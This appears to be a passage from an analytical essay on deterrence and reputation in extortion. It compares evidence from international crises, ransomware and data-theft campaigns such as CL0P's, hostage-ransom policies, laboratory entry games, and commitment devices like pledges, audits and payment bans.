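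Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that strategic behaviour would produce this pattern. Leaders who make a public threat and then back down look weak at home, so a state that expects resistance will not issue a challenge unless it cares a great deal about the issue. Once it has issued one, it learns little from the defender's warning because it already expected resistance. A state that expects no resistance may issue a challenge with much less at stake, and a warning can then be enough to make it give up. Lebow and Stein kept only the cases with serious threats on both sides, which are the cases where deterrence was most likely to fail.

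When challengers act on a target's reputation, the success rate of its threats can be misleading. Suppose 100 states are considering a challenge to a neighbour. Ten will go ahead whatever happens, and 90 will back down at the first sign of resistance. If the neighbour has a reputation for giving in, all 100 challenge it. It threatens to fight each time, 90 back down, and its threats have a success rate of 90%. If it has a reputation for fighting, only the ten determined states challenge it, and its threats fail every time. Someone who studied only the crises would conclude that a reputation for fighting is a handicap, although it prevented 90 crises.

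In Fearon's account, a more credible threat is more likely to work in any single crisis. More credible threats seem less likely to work only when researchers compare crises that different sorts of challengers started.

Some of his evidence comes from the crisis of July 1914. Austrian leaders already expected Serbia to reject their ultimatum, so Serbia's mobilization, though a credible signal, did not deter them. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, thought Russia was about as likely to fight as not, and Russian preparations did not deter him either. He thought British intervention was less likely. When a clear British warning reached Berlin on 29 July, he twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint, although he still doubted that Britain would fight. The cables came too late to have any effect. In a dispute over Venezuelan debts in 1903, Germany had expected the United States to stay out. An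 American naval build-up in the Caribbean was enough to make Germany accept arbitration, though historians still argue about whether Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war.

Fearon chose these cases to illustrate the argument, and they depend on historians' judgements about what leaders believed. Statistical tests are harder to design because nobody recorded those beliefs at the time. In an earlier paper, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), Fearon instead used what outsiders could have known about a defender's interests before the crisis. If the argument is right, threats should fail more often when those prior interests are stronger. Signorino and Tarar (2006) built the states' strategic choices into the statistical model. They found that the chances of successful deterrence and of war need not rise or fall steadily with the factors that influence them, although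 standard methods assume that they do.

The same selection can make a tough target look soft. Suppose a firm has a premium of 6, and attackers who have read its files can tell whether its loss from refusing would be above or below 5. If the loss is below 5, the firm will never pay, so the attackers make no demand. If it is above 5, a demand of 2 succeeds 40% of the time and brings in 0.8 on average, which is more than the attack costs. The firm's record then shows a pay rate of 40%, compared with 20% if demands came at random. An observer who did not know that attackers made demands only when the loss was above 5 would estimate the firm's premium at 4.

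### Second demands and second attacks

A ransomware victim that pays may face further demands from the group it paid, or another attack months or years later. A later attack by a different group is the better test of whether threateners act on a target's record, because a group that demands more has learned from its own dealings that the victim will pay.

In the Dutch police and incident-response files, Meurs and colleagues found that at least 9 of the 119 victims that paid (7.6%) faced a further demand. The attackers usually claimed that the first payment covered only some of the servers, or they invented a fee. None of the nine demands concerned stolen data that the attackers had failed to delete. One manufacturer paid €6,000, immediately received a demand for another €4,500, and got its files back after paying that too. (Meurs and colleagues altered the sums slightly to protect the victims.)

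Another organization paid €10,000, and the attackers then demanded about €1.3 million, or €10,000 for each server. It refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. Under the threshold rule, this would imply a premium of at least €1.2 million, but the organization may have refused because it doubted the attackers would keep their word after already breaking it. Backups were missing or useless in almost all of the nine cases, so the attackers had reason to demand a second payment whatever they thought of the victim's policy.

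Later attacks were rarer, with 17 of the 481 victims (3.5%) suffering another ransomware incident. Two of them had refused to pay and restored their backups onto systems that were still infected, which let the attackers back in within days. Most of the others were attacked again at least a year later, and some of these had paid the first time while others had not. No victim that paid was attacked again within a year. Meurs and colleagues conclude that payment probably did not determine who was attacked again.

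The sample of 119 payers is too small to rule out that paying greatly raises the risk of another attack. Estimates cited in the study put the yearly risk of a ransomware attack at about 1.3% for a large Dutch company and 0.6% for a medium-sized one. If the normal risk is 1% and paying triples it, the 119 payers would suffer between three and four attacks on average in the following year. With a reporting rate of 40%, the police would hear of one or two on average, but the chance that they heard of none would still be about one in four.

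Surveys give much higher figures. Proofpoint found that 37% of the organizations that had paid faced a second demand. The share was 22% in Britain, according to SC Media, and 45% in Singapore and 48% in India, according to Proofpoint's releases for those countries. Each national figure comes from about 80 people on average, only some of whom worked for organizations that had paid. In an older survey by the insurer Hiscox, nearly a third of the victims that paid were asked for more, according to TechRadar's *80% of firms that experienced a ransomware attack have paid up*.

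To match Proofpoint's 37%, the Dutch files would need 44 such cases instead of nine. Some cases are probably missing, because a victim may not tell the police about a demand that arrives after the file is closed. Proofpoint's respondents also described a later period, when attackers stole data more often. A group that both encrypts and steals data can demand money first for the key and then for not releasing the data, and a respondent could reasonably count the latter as a second demand. A respondent could also count a demand from a different group that attacked later.

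The two sources disagree about how often paying restores access to data, as well as about repeat demands. IT Brew's *Paying a ransom doesn’t stop cybercriminals* reports that only 56% of the organizations in Proofpoint's survey regained access to their data after paying once. In the Dutch files, three of the 119 payers never received a key and another eight received one that was late or faulty. Such a wide gap on the simpler question of access suggests that the victims in the survey had worse experiences, or that the way they were asked produced more negative answers.

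The effect of paying is also hard to isolate in surveys of later attacks. The Star's *Companies hit by ransomware often targeted again, research says* (2022) reports Hiscox's finding that 36% of companies that paid were "hit again", but we can't judge the effect of paying from that figure without knowing how many of the companies that refused were hit again too. A survey by the security company Barracuda, described in ITPro's *Nearly one-third of ransomware victims are hit multiple times*, comes closer to that comparison. It found that 31% of victims suffered more than one attack, and that the pay rate was 32% overall and 37% among organizations attacked at least twice. Paying may have attracted the second attack, but those organizations also had more occasions to pay, which alone would raise the share that had paid at least once.

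Attackers also have a reputation to protect. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models a criminal who decides after each payment whether to return the files, which takes a little effort. New victims look at how the criminal treated the last n people who paid. If n is 1, cheating once destroys the criminal's income, so a patient criminal always returns the files. If n is large, one broken promise lowers the next ransoms by only about 1/n, and occasional cheating is profitable. If victims cannot tell one criminal group from another, a criminal gains nothing by returning files.

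That could explain why double-crossing was rare among the groups in the Dutch files and more common elsewhere, particularly with stolen data, where a victim cannot check whether the criminals kept their word. When police took over the systems of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found data that victims had paid it to delete. Coveware describes a case from June 2026 in which a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. After somebody reportedly paid for their deletion, a second group was found to have samples of the data and the names of Klue's customers. Its threats depended on having a copy of the data, so Klue's customers would have been exposed to them whatever policy each one followed.

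### CL0P and the average victim

The data-theft group CL0P makes it easier to see what attackers respond to, because it has repeated the same plan for years. It buys or finds an unknown flaw in software that many companies use to move or store files, copies as much data as it can before anyone notices, and then sends demands to all the companies at once. It does not encrypt anything. Coveware estimated how many victims paid in each campaign, using only the cases it had handled. The last column is the product of Coveware's estimates.

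| Campaign | Organizations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, early 2023 | 100 to 150 | About 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, mid-2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None seen | None seen |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Not stated | Very low | Not stated |

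Coveware gives several reasons for the decline. Many MOVEit victims could work out what CL0P had taken, and much of the Cleo data was not sensitive. Victims of the Oracle campaign held sensitive data and often could not tell what was missing, but very few even replied. Coveware believes companies have learned that paying does not free them from having to notify customers, from lawsuits, or from later demands. In terms of the threshold rule, paying avoids less of the loss than before, so companies can refuse more often even if their premiums have not increased.

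The pay rate in the third campaign was a tenth of the rate in the first, but the number of payers probably rose. Coveware says the Accellion flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. If the MOVEit flaw cost $300,000 and exposed 2,500 organizations, CL0P spent $120 on each. With 2.5% of them paying, an average ransom of $4,800 would have covered the purchase, though not the group's other expenses. Only an extremely low pay rate across victims would deter an attacker with costs like that.

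Shell's experience suggests that a single company's record has little influence on such a group. According to The Record's *Oil and gas giant Shell confirms it was impacted by Clop ransomware*, CL0P obtained Shell's data through Accellion in 2021 and again through MOVEit in 2023. Shell said during the 2023 incident that it was not communicating with the hackers. The group then published the data, according to The Next Web's *Cl0p claims a mass hack of Shell, Philips, and dozens more*. In August 2026, CL0P named Shell again, along with nearly 50 other companies.

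*Hackers Claim Mass Data Theft From Shell, Philips, GE, Fiserv* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, quotes threat analyst Brandon Parsons as saying that the hacking group CL0P doesn't "really target a specific company". The group looks for a flaw in popular software, and its victims are whoever uses it. Parsons had warned in July that CL0P was exploiting flaws in two engineering programs made by PTC. Shell confirmed only that it was aware of a possible incident.

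One company cannot settle the question, and Shell comes to mind because its name appeared three times. Companies that refused in 2023 and never heard from CL0P again don't make headlines. A large company also uses a lot of software, so it is likely to turn up in many campaigns. Still, if CL0P learns who its victims are only after it has their data, a record of refusing could at most influence how hard it presses them.

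If that is how the group works, a company gains almost nothing for itself by refusing, because it is one victim among hundreds or thousands. A company that cares only about its own future has no reason to set k above zero for such threats. Attackers who choose victims one by one, as the Silent Ransom Group did with law firms, have more reason to find out how a particular firm responded to past threats.

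It is unclear how much CL0P responds even to the average. It began the Oracle campaign after the Cleo campaign had brought in no payments that Coveware could see, and began another in 2026 after most Oracle victims had ignored it. In February 2026, Coveware expected data thieves to return to encryption, but CL0P had not done so by August. A few large payments outside Coveware's caseload might have kept the business profitable, or the group may be slow to give up a method that once worked.

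### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

Governments have argued about the same question over hostages for half a century. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler argue against paying on statistical grounds. They sorted countries into three groups by how often each country made concessions, and counted the terrorist kidnappings associated with each group over time. They modelled kidnappings as occurring at an average rate that can jump at dates inferred from the data, and estimated how that rate responds to earlier events.

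Brandt and colleagues found that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. Deaths among the terrorists generally did not reduce later kidnappings, a result Brandt and colleagues connect with the growing share of religious fundamentalist groups.

The study follows events in order, so it can show that kidnappings rose after concessions, but it has more difficulty showing that the concessions caused the rise. A militant group that captures new territory can hold hostages safely for months, which helps it obtain ransoms and take more people. Kidnappings would then rise after successful negotiations even if the negotiations encouraged nobody. Governments also deny paying ransoms, so some concessions are missing from the data.

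Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman of the think tank New America reached a different conclusion in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017). They collected 1,185 cases since 2001 in which terrorists, militants or pirates kidnapped Westerners. Citizens of countries that made concessions did not seem to be kidnapped at disproportionate rates. But refusing to pay did seem to affect what happened to hostages. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their European hostages but only 25% of their American ones.

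This comparison covers more victims, but it lacks a good measure of how many people were at risk. Suppose a country that refuses to pay has 1,000 citizens working in a dangerous region, and a country that pays has 500. If kidnappers seize ten from each, the totals are equal, but the paying country's citizens face twice the risk. To measure exposure accurately, researchers would need to know where people travelled, what work they did and how well they were guarded. Countries also differ in how many journalists and aid workers they send and how many soldiers are there to protect them.

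Brian Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s, reviewed the longer history for the research organization RAND in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018) and found little convincing evidence that the policy deters kidnappers. Kidnappers often want publicity, the release of prisoners or leverage over a local government, and the number of kidnappings depends heavily on local conditions such as a civil war or a weak police force. A review like this can show that other causes matter a good deal, but not how many more Americans would have been kidnapped under a policy of paying ransoms.

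These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they answer different questions. Brandt and colleagues ask whether concessions lead to more kidnappings, while New America asks whether kidnappers prefer the citizens of countries that concede. Kidnappers who stop a car may see only that the passengers are foreign and learn their nationality later. If so, ransoms from some governments would make any Westerner a more attractive target, and a government that refused to pay would lose hostages without making its own citizens safer than other Westerners. It would be in the same position as a company that refuses to pay CL0P.

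### Whether leaders remember who backed down

Two books argue that a country's own record matters less in international crises than leaders tend to think, even though states can usually tell one another apart, which should make the record matter more. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied what decision-makers said to each other about their opponents' threats during the crises before the Second World War, the confrontations over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis. He found that they asked whether the opponent had the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to make it worthwhile, and seldom relied on whether it had kept its word before.

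In terms of the threshold rule, the leaders Press describes try to work out L for the present case and pay little attention to what the past might show about k. This is sensible if they think that all states follow much the same rule and that circumstances explain most differences in behaviour.

Jonathan Mercer argues in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that adversaries can earn a reputation for firmness but rarely one for weakness. His reasoning is that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. A state dislikes it when an adversary stands firm and concludes that the adversary is resolute, but it welcomes a retreat and attributes it to the adversary's difficult position at the time. Mercer found support for this account in three crises before the First World War.

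That would help a target with a conditional policy. As the first example of a record showed, threateners who are undecided between premiums of 6 and 4 should learn very little from three refusals and a payment. If they attribute the payment to unusual circumstances and ignore it, the three refusals alone make them 70% sure that the premium is 6. Payments do happen in bad cases, but they are still informative, because a firm with a smaller premium pays in more of those cases.

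In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answer both books by arguing that the records of crisis meetings are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation. A country's past behaviour is known before a crisis begins and has already influenced the decision to start one, so during the crisis leaders talk about what is new, such as troop movements and the interests at stake. If reputation works, its effects should show up in which countries face challenges in the first place. This is the same distinction Fearon draws between general and immediate deterrence.

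They therefore compared how countries had behaved in past military disputes with how often others challenged them afterwards. Countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges than countries that had stood firm. Unlike Press and Mercer, they could count years without a challenge as evidence, because their data covered all countries in all years.

The result is still a correlation. A country may back down because it is weak, and its neighbours may challenge it later because of that weakness rather than its earlier retreat. Statistical controls for military strength help, but they don't capture everything a neighbour can see, such as an army's morale or a divided government. The documents Press studied show leaders' reasons directly, but only for threats that someone had already decided to make. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's evidence is therefore more relevant to a target that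 wants to avoid threats altogether.

### Entry games in the laboratory

Experimenters can remove much of this uncertainty because they can see when a potential challenger stays away. They also decide who faces whom, so they can separate the effect of a defender's record from the effects of its size or location.

Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin tested the chain store problem in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (1994). Some earlier experiments had looked for companies that deliberately lost money to drive out rivals and found almost none. Jung and colleagues added the condition that Kreps and Wilson's theory requires, a chance that the chain gains from fighting. One participant played the chain against a series of entrants, who could see how it had treated earlier entrants but not whether it gained from fighting.

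As the theory predicts, chains that lost money by fighting still often fought early entrants, and they became more willing to share the market towards the end of the series. Their behaviour did not match the theory's exact probabilities, but the experiment shows that ordinary people will accept a loss to build a reputation when later opponents are watching and unsure about them.

In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter (2011) varied how many entrants a defender would meet. A defender who will meet more entrants has more to gain from fighting early. Participants generally built reputations and benefited from doing so, because later entrants took notice. But some did not respond to the length of the series as the model predicted. Tingley and Walter think people differ in their preferences and in how far ahead they reason, which a model with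 identical, calculating players leaves out.

The entrants in these experiments knew the payoffs, saw a short and accurate record, and had no other reason to choose one defender over another. A ransomware group that buys a list of vulnerable companies knows far less about each of them. The experiments therefore show that people can act on a target's past when they are shown it, but the CL0P campaigns suggest that some real threateners never look it up.

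Each defender's loss from fighting also stayed the same in every round of the games, so entrants had to judge only whether a defender was the kind that fights, and one act of sharing was strong evidence that it was not. To find out whether people can recognize a threshold rule, an experimenter would have to vary the loss from round to round, show it to only some entrants, and compare how the two groups react to a defender that shares only when the loss is large.

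## How a target can make its rule known, and what that costs

A target whose threateners never look up its record can try to tell them its rule directly. The methods range in strength from a simple announcement to a law that forbids payment. Soft targets want to send the same message as tough ones, so observers learn from it only if soft targets would lose by copying it or could not copy it at all.

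### Announcements and pledges

A company that would give in to threats can still promise never to pay, and it loses nothing by doing so. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that targets want to seem firm whatever their real policy is, so observers should consider only how strong a signal is.

The broadest promise of this kind comes from the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of governments whose members jointly declared in 2023 that institutions under their national governments' authority should not pay ransoms. The declaration carries no penalty, and outsiders can't check whether members have kept to it because there is no public count of demands and payments. It doesn't cover companies. Restrictions on government agencies are now common around the world but seldom extend to local government, according to CPO Magazine's *UK Preparing Ban on Ransomware Payments for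 Public Sector and Critical Infrastructure*.

Appeals not to pay may still influence other targets. Chen, Wang and Lang, in *Coping with Digital Extortion*, report a laboratory game in which an attacker chose between two defenders, each with data worth 100. Some defenders read an appeal not to pay, and others read that 62% of people had not paid. Chen and colleagues estimate that the appeal raised the value defenders placed on refusing by about 56, and the statistic by about 23. But attackers responded to both messages by demanding less, and only the appeal significantly reduced how often defenders paid.

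A target can strengthen an announcement by making it embarrassing to break. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) described governments that make public statements before a negotiation to stir up opinion at home against any concession. The statement is then more credible because the government would suffer for going back on it.

Suppose a firm with no premium vows never to pay and would lose 6 in credibility if it did. It will now pay a demand of 2 only if refusing would cost it more than 8, just like a firm with a premium of 6, so a soft firm that copies this vow is no longer soft. But the firm loses the 6 whenever it pays, which happens in 20% of cases. If it could lose that much every time it paid, its average cost per threat would rise from 3.6 to 4.8, slightly less than the 5 it would lose by always refusing.

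A firm may be able to lose its credibility only once. After the first payment it has none left to lose, so it pays the next demand of 2 whenever its loss would exceed 2. Even the first time, a firm may have little to lose by breaking its policy. If nearly all British companies with a no-payment policy have broken it, as the Cohesity survey suggests, customers and shareholders can't be punishing them very heavily.

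A firm will find it harder to back a conditional vow by staking its credibility. Outsiders who hear of a payment can't tell whether it broke the vow, so the firm would lose little credibility by breaking it.

### Coinbase's refusal

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase publicly refused an extortion demand. It disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer service agents to copy customers' data and had then demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. CyberScoop quotes the company's answer as "We said no." According to Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, the company set up a $20 million fund to reward information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. It also promised to reimburse eligible customers whom the criminals had tricked into sending them money.

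Fortune (2025) reported an initial estimate that the incident would cost $180 million to $400 million, including reimbursements, and the company's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) recorded $307 million in incident expenses for the quarter. If paying the ransom would have avoided all of those expenses, the refusal would imply a deterrence premium of at least $287 million.

But much of the expense probably had little to do with refusing. The criminals had already used the data to deceive customers, and paying would not have recovered the money those customers lost or guaranteed that every copy of the data was deleted. Coinbase might have had to tell customers about the theft even if it had paid. If paying would have saved it less than $20 million, even a company with no premium would have refused.

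Observers therefore learn that Coinbase's L − k was below $20 million in this case, but not the size of L or k. Firms that lose little by refusing can copy the gesture, and observers cannot tell from one reported refusal how the same firm handled demands they never heard about.

Coinbase's reward is harder to copy than its words. If Coinbase expected to pay the reward in full, it was giving up everything it saved by refusing the ransom, which a firm concerned only with this case would not do. But the reward depends on a conviction, so Coinbase may never have to pay it. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports an arrest that December, but its opening does not say whether anyone had earned the reward.

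A reward can also deter attackers who learn nothing about the company's policy, because it gives their accomplices a reason to betray them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats a counterthreat as an added cost to the threatener if the target is certain to carry it out. If a reward raised the cost of attacking firm A from 0.5 to 1, attackers would stay away, since their best demand brings in only 0.9. Firm A would not need to raise its premium of 4 or persuade anyone that its premium was higher.

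### Handing over the decision

Schelling observed that a negotiator who cannot make concessions may be in a stronger position than one who can. A target can give up its power to concede by handing the decision to someone with strict instructions or different interests. In his example, a car insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

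The same reasoning applies to extortion. Suppose each refusal saves the 100 firms in an industry a total of 20 in later losses, spread evenly. A firm acting alone saves only 0.2 by refusing, so it has little reason to refuse. An insurer that covers all the losses of 30 of those firms saves 6, and would choose a premium of 6 for each of them.

Threateners who know that the insurer decides can judge all 30 firms by the insurer's rule, which also has a longer record than any single firm's. Even a soft firm is bound once it joins, because the insurer will refuse on its behalf, unless the firm cheats by keeping a way to pay without the insurer. A threatener who suspects this will contact the firm's directors privately, and they may give in if the insurer's refusal would ruin them. The insurer may also have a reason to pay if its contract makes it bear a large loss but gives it only a small part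 of the benefit of deterrence.

The UK government considered a limited version of delegation in which officials would have a say in whether victims paid. Its January 2025 consultation proposed a "payment prevention regime" that, according to Hansard (2025), would let the government block payments. Victims outside the sectors facing a ban would have had to tell officials before they paid. But *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers set out a plan on 3 December 2026 to ask victims to disclose payments only after making them, when officials could no longer stop them.

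### Published criteria and audited counts

A target that wants to keep a conditional rule and convince outsiders that it follows the rule could let an independent auditor check its losses. The target would publish its criteria, such as a premium of 6, and the auditor would report each year how many demands the target received, how many it paid, and whether each decision followed the criteria.

This could save observers a lot of time. When the demand is 2, premiums of 6 and 4 lead to different responses only if the loss would be between 6 and 8, which happens in one case in five. If the auditor can measure losses exactly, the first such case shows which premium the target uses. Observers would reach that case after five cases on average, compared with about 33 when they see only payments and refusals.

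A soft firm that copied the criteria would fail the audit, unless it could mislead the auditor about its losses. If a firm with a premium of 4 overstates every loss by 2, its decisions fit a premium of 6 perfectly. The firm will be tempted to do this because the auditor has to estimate what would have happened after a refusal, mostly from evidence the firm supplies. It could also pay some demands without telling the auditor.

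One remedy is to record each system's value before any attack. An insurer could charge more for a higher declared loss, so that exaggerating would cost the firm money. Luo and Wolitzky found that even a slight harm from lying can make private information usable, although it would take a much larger harm to stop a firm that might gain a lot from one false estimate.

Schelling makes a related point that the legal right to be sued lets a company make promises others can rely on, even though it sounds like a burden. A firm whose investors could sue over a false audit statement has more to lose by lying than one that posts the same numbers on a website. However, the audit has to cover every demand, and it has to continue, because a clean report from five years ago is weak evidence about a board that has since changed.

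### Bans on payment

A legal ban may be the strongest commitment, because the target cannot cancel it when a threat arrives. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) describes a planned ban on ransom payments by hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. It would extend an existing ban on payments by government departments, according to Taylor Wessing's account of the consultation. As of early December 2026 the new ban is not law, but the government intends to include it in a National Security Bill.

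If everyone obeyed such a law, an attacker could infer an organization's rule from whether the law covered it. But the government will tell infrastructure operators privately that the ban covers them and, for security reasons, will not publish a full list. Martin reports that a government spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban could deter criminals who do not know which companies it covers. Attackers can easily recognize a school or a council, so this is mainly a problem for private companies.

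Suppose companies covered by the ban never pay, attackers cannot tell which companies those are, and all other companies have no premium and the same range of losses as firm A. Attackers who demand 5 collect an average of 2.5 from each company outside the ban. If an attack costs 0.5, attacking at random remains profitable until the ban covers 80% of victims. If the list of covered companies were public, attackers could avoid them and concentrate on the others, which would protect the listed companies but expose the rest to more attacks.

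A ban's effect also depends on its enforcement. A fine of 30 with a one-in-five chance of detection adds 6 to the expected cost of paying, the same as a premium of 6. A victim facing a demand of 2 would still break the law if refusing meant losing more than 8. Secret payments would then undermine the rule in the cases where attackers do the most harm.

Chen and colleagues tested a penalty on defenders who paid the ransom, set at 15% of the value of the data. Attackers demanded less, but neither payments nor attacks became significantly less frequent. In their game, attackers know what the data is worth. If a defender would pay 100 to recover data worth 100, the attacker can demand 85, and the defender still pays 100 in total, including the penalty. Real attackers know less about their victims, so a penalty should reduce payments more than it did in the laboratory.

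There is little evidence on compliance outside the laboratory. Paying a group under sanctions is already illegal in Britain, yet Martin reports that the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only recently. North Carolina and Florida passed laws in 2021 and 2022 that stop state and local bodies from paying ransoms. In 2024 the group RansomHub nevertheless attacked Florida's health department, then published stolen data when it received no payment. The department complied with the law, but the law did not deter this attack, and we cannot tell from one case how many others it prevented.

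A 1991 Italian law allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of victims' families, and kidnappings for ransom became rare over the following decade. But kidnappings were already well below their 1970s peak, police work had improved, and some families still found ways to pay. The law may have helped, but the decline alone is not enough to tell how much.

### What threateners can do with a known rule

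A threatener who knows a threshold rule can look for ways to push the target over its threshold. Suppose firm A adopts a premium of 6 and everyone believes it. If the firm's losses are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a threatener's best return is 0.4, which is less than an attack costs. The table shows what happens if threateners can raise the maximum loss and the spread stays even.

| Worst loss | Best demand | Pay rate | Threatener's average takings | Premium needed to deter an attack costing 0.5 |
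|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 7.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 30% | 1.35 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 7 | 35% | 2.45 | 13.7 |

An increase from 10 to 10.6 is enough to make attacks profitable. At 15, the threatener could spend up to 0.85 extra per attack on doing more damage without losing money. A threatener who did not know the rule might also try this, but a published premium makes it easier to calculate whether it is worthwhile.

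The firm can close this gap by limiting how often it pays instead of keeping its premium fixed. Under the rule from *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, firm A would pay a demand of 2 in slightly less than the worst quarter of its cases. If its worst loss rose to 15, it would stop paying for losses below 11.25, and threateners would gain nothing from the extra harm. But the firm would suffer more of that harm, and it could adjust only after noticing that its losses had changed.

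Attackers can exploit published exceptions in a similar way. Suppose a water company pays 5 when an attack endangers lives and nothing otherwise. If 5% of ordinary attacks endanger lives, attackers collect 0.25 on average, which is too little to make attacking worthwhile. If they can raise that share to 20% by attacking the treatment plant instead of the billing system, they collect 1 on average, so an exception meant to protect people gives attackers a reason to endanger them.

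Keeping the details of the exception secret makes it harder for attackers to cause damage that qualifies, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether a payment was legitimate. Britain may face this choice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* reports that security minister Dan Jarvis said the ban would include national security exemptions. Attackers could learn from detailed public criteria which kind of damage might qualify, but with vague criteria they would have to guess how often an exemption might apply.

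Threateners who believe that a target never pays, without exception, gain nothing by causing more harm. But the target bears the worst losses in full, and a single payment can undo the effect of years of refusals. If observers are 95% sure that a firm never pays and think the only alternative is firm A's premium of 4, a demand of 3 is worth less than 0.05 to them. After one confirmed payment, it is worth 0.9.

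### Threateners with an audience

So far the threatener has attacked only when it expected to be paid. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that a threatener may also want to punish a target that will never pay, because others are watching. An extortionist with twenty victims who burns down one shop may frighten the other nineteen into paying. If the fire raises each one's chance of paying a demand of 2 by ten percentage points, the extortionist gains 3.8 in expected payments.

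Armstrong considers how the numbers on each side change this:

- With one threatener and many targets, extortion works well, and even a target known for refusing may suffer as a warning to others.
- With many threateners and one target, the target has the audience. It has a strong reason to resist, while threateners have no other victims to impress. A government that will not negotiate with terrorists is Armstrong's example.
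- With one of each, as with the two superpowers in the Cold War, the result depends on the individuals involved.
- With many on both sides, several stable patterns are possible, and a threatener may attack for reasons unrelated to the particular target.

Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, in which someone threatens to wreck a deal that would benefit both sides. A reputation for wrecking deals is less useful because future partners can go elsewhere, which victims of extortion usually can't do. A commenter was unsure whether Walmart squeezing its suppliers was extortion or brinkmanship, and Armstrong replied that it was closer to extortion if the suppliers had no other buyer. The distinction therefore depends on whether a target can walk away, and many real cases will be unclear.

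Ransomware belongs mostly in the last group, with many attackers and many victims. But a single group with a leak site also resembles Armstrong's lone extortionist, because its next victims can see when it publishes a refuser's files. A firm's record of refusal may discourage other groups from attacking while giving the group with the leak site a reason to carry out its threat.

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models how a threatener builds such a reputation, reversing the roles in Kreps and Wilson's model. A threatener meets a series of targets, each of whom sees what happened to the earlier ones. An ordinary threatener would rather not carry out a threat, because doing so leaves it worse off, but there is a small chance that the threatener is a tough type that always carries out its threats. Some targets never pay, and the threatener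 cannot tell in advance which ones.

Suppose carrying out the threat costs the threatener 1 and the target 5, one target in ten never pays, and targets put a 5% probability on the tough type. A single target will pay at most 0.25, which is 5% of 5. With two targets, the first will pay up to about 1.13, because even an ordinary threatener will punish a refusal about 18% of the time. It does so because punishing raises the probability the second target puts on the tough type from 5% to 22%, and the most that target will pay from 0.25 to 1.11.

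With three targets, an ordinary threatener will certainly punish the first if it refuses, so that target will pay the full 5. Even with only two targets, a weak reputation is worth something, because the threatener can adjust its demand to suit even a slight fear of punishment. In Kreps and Wilson's chain store game, by contrast, a weak reputation is worth nothing in a short series.

Dal Bó and colleagues apply the model to Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, who took bribes from defendants. Two men he had sentenced to death without receiving a bribe argued that his corruption had given him a reason to be harsh with them. Judge Richard Posner replied that an incentive to favour the prosecution did not prove that Maloney had acted on it. The legal scholar Ian Ayres disagreed, partly because harsh sentences for those who did not pay would help a corrupt judge extract money from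 others.

Dal Bó and colleagues say that their model settles this dispute in Ayres's favour. The model proves that a judge can have such an incentive even with a short career ahead and little reputation for toughness, but it cannot prove what Maloney did in any one trial, which was Posner's question.

Targets in the model also have a reason to make their rules known early. Refusers suffer because the threatener discovers their policy only after making the threat. In the example with two targets, suppose everyone knows that the first never pays. If the threatener leaves it alone, the second will still pay up to 0.25. If the threatener threatens it anyway, an ordinary threatener expects to gain nothing overall, because it loses as much by punishing as it earns later. It does better to skip the known refuser, as long as the second target does not see this as weakness.

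Armstrong's extortionist reaches the opposite conclusion because punishing one victim is enough to persuade many others. Which conclusion is right for a particular criminal depends on how much its next victims learn from an example. A target can influence this only slightly, by making its policy as clear to other targets as to the threatener, so that they understand why the threatener passed it over.

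### A simple rule or a conditional one

The first argument for never paying is that the rule is easy to understand and apply. Threateners need far fewer cases to recognize it, an employee can follow it without estimating anything, and a court can enforce it. The rule also protects the target from its own judgement. People estimate the loss from refusing in the middle of a crisis, often while the threatener exaggerates the danger, and they can usually find a reason to make an exception.

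Always refusing costs a firm more than a conditional rule only when a threat arrives. At a demand of 2, a firm that always refuses loses 5 on average per threat, while a firm that follows the conditional rule with a premium of 6 loses 3.6. If misunderstanding the conditional rule leads threateners to make 39% more threats, the two policies cost the same, and with any larger increase never paying is cheaper. An increase of that size is plausible when threateners choose their victims individually, because observers learn a conditional rule slowly.

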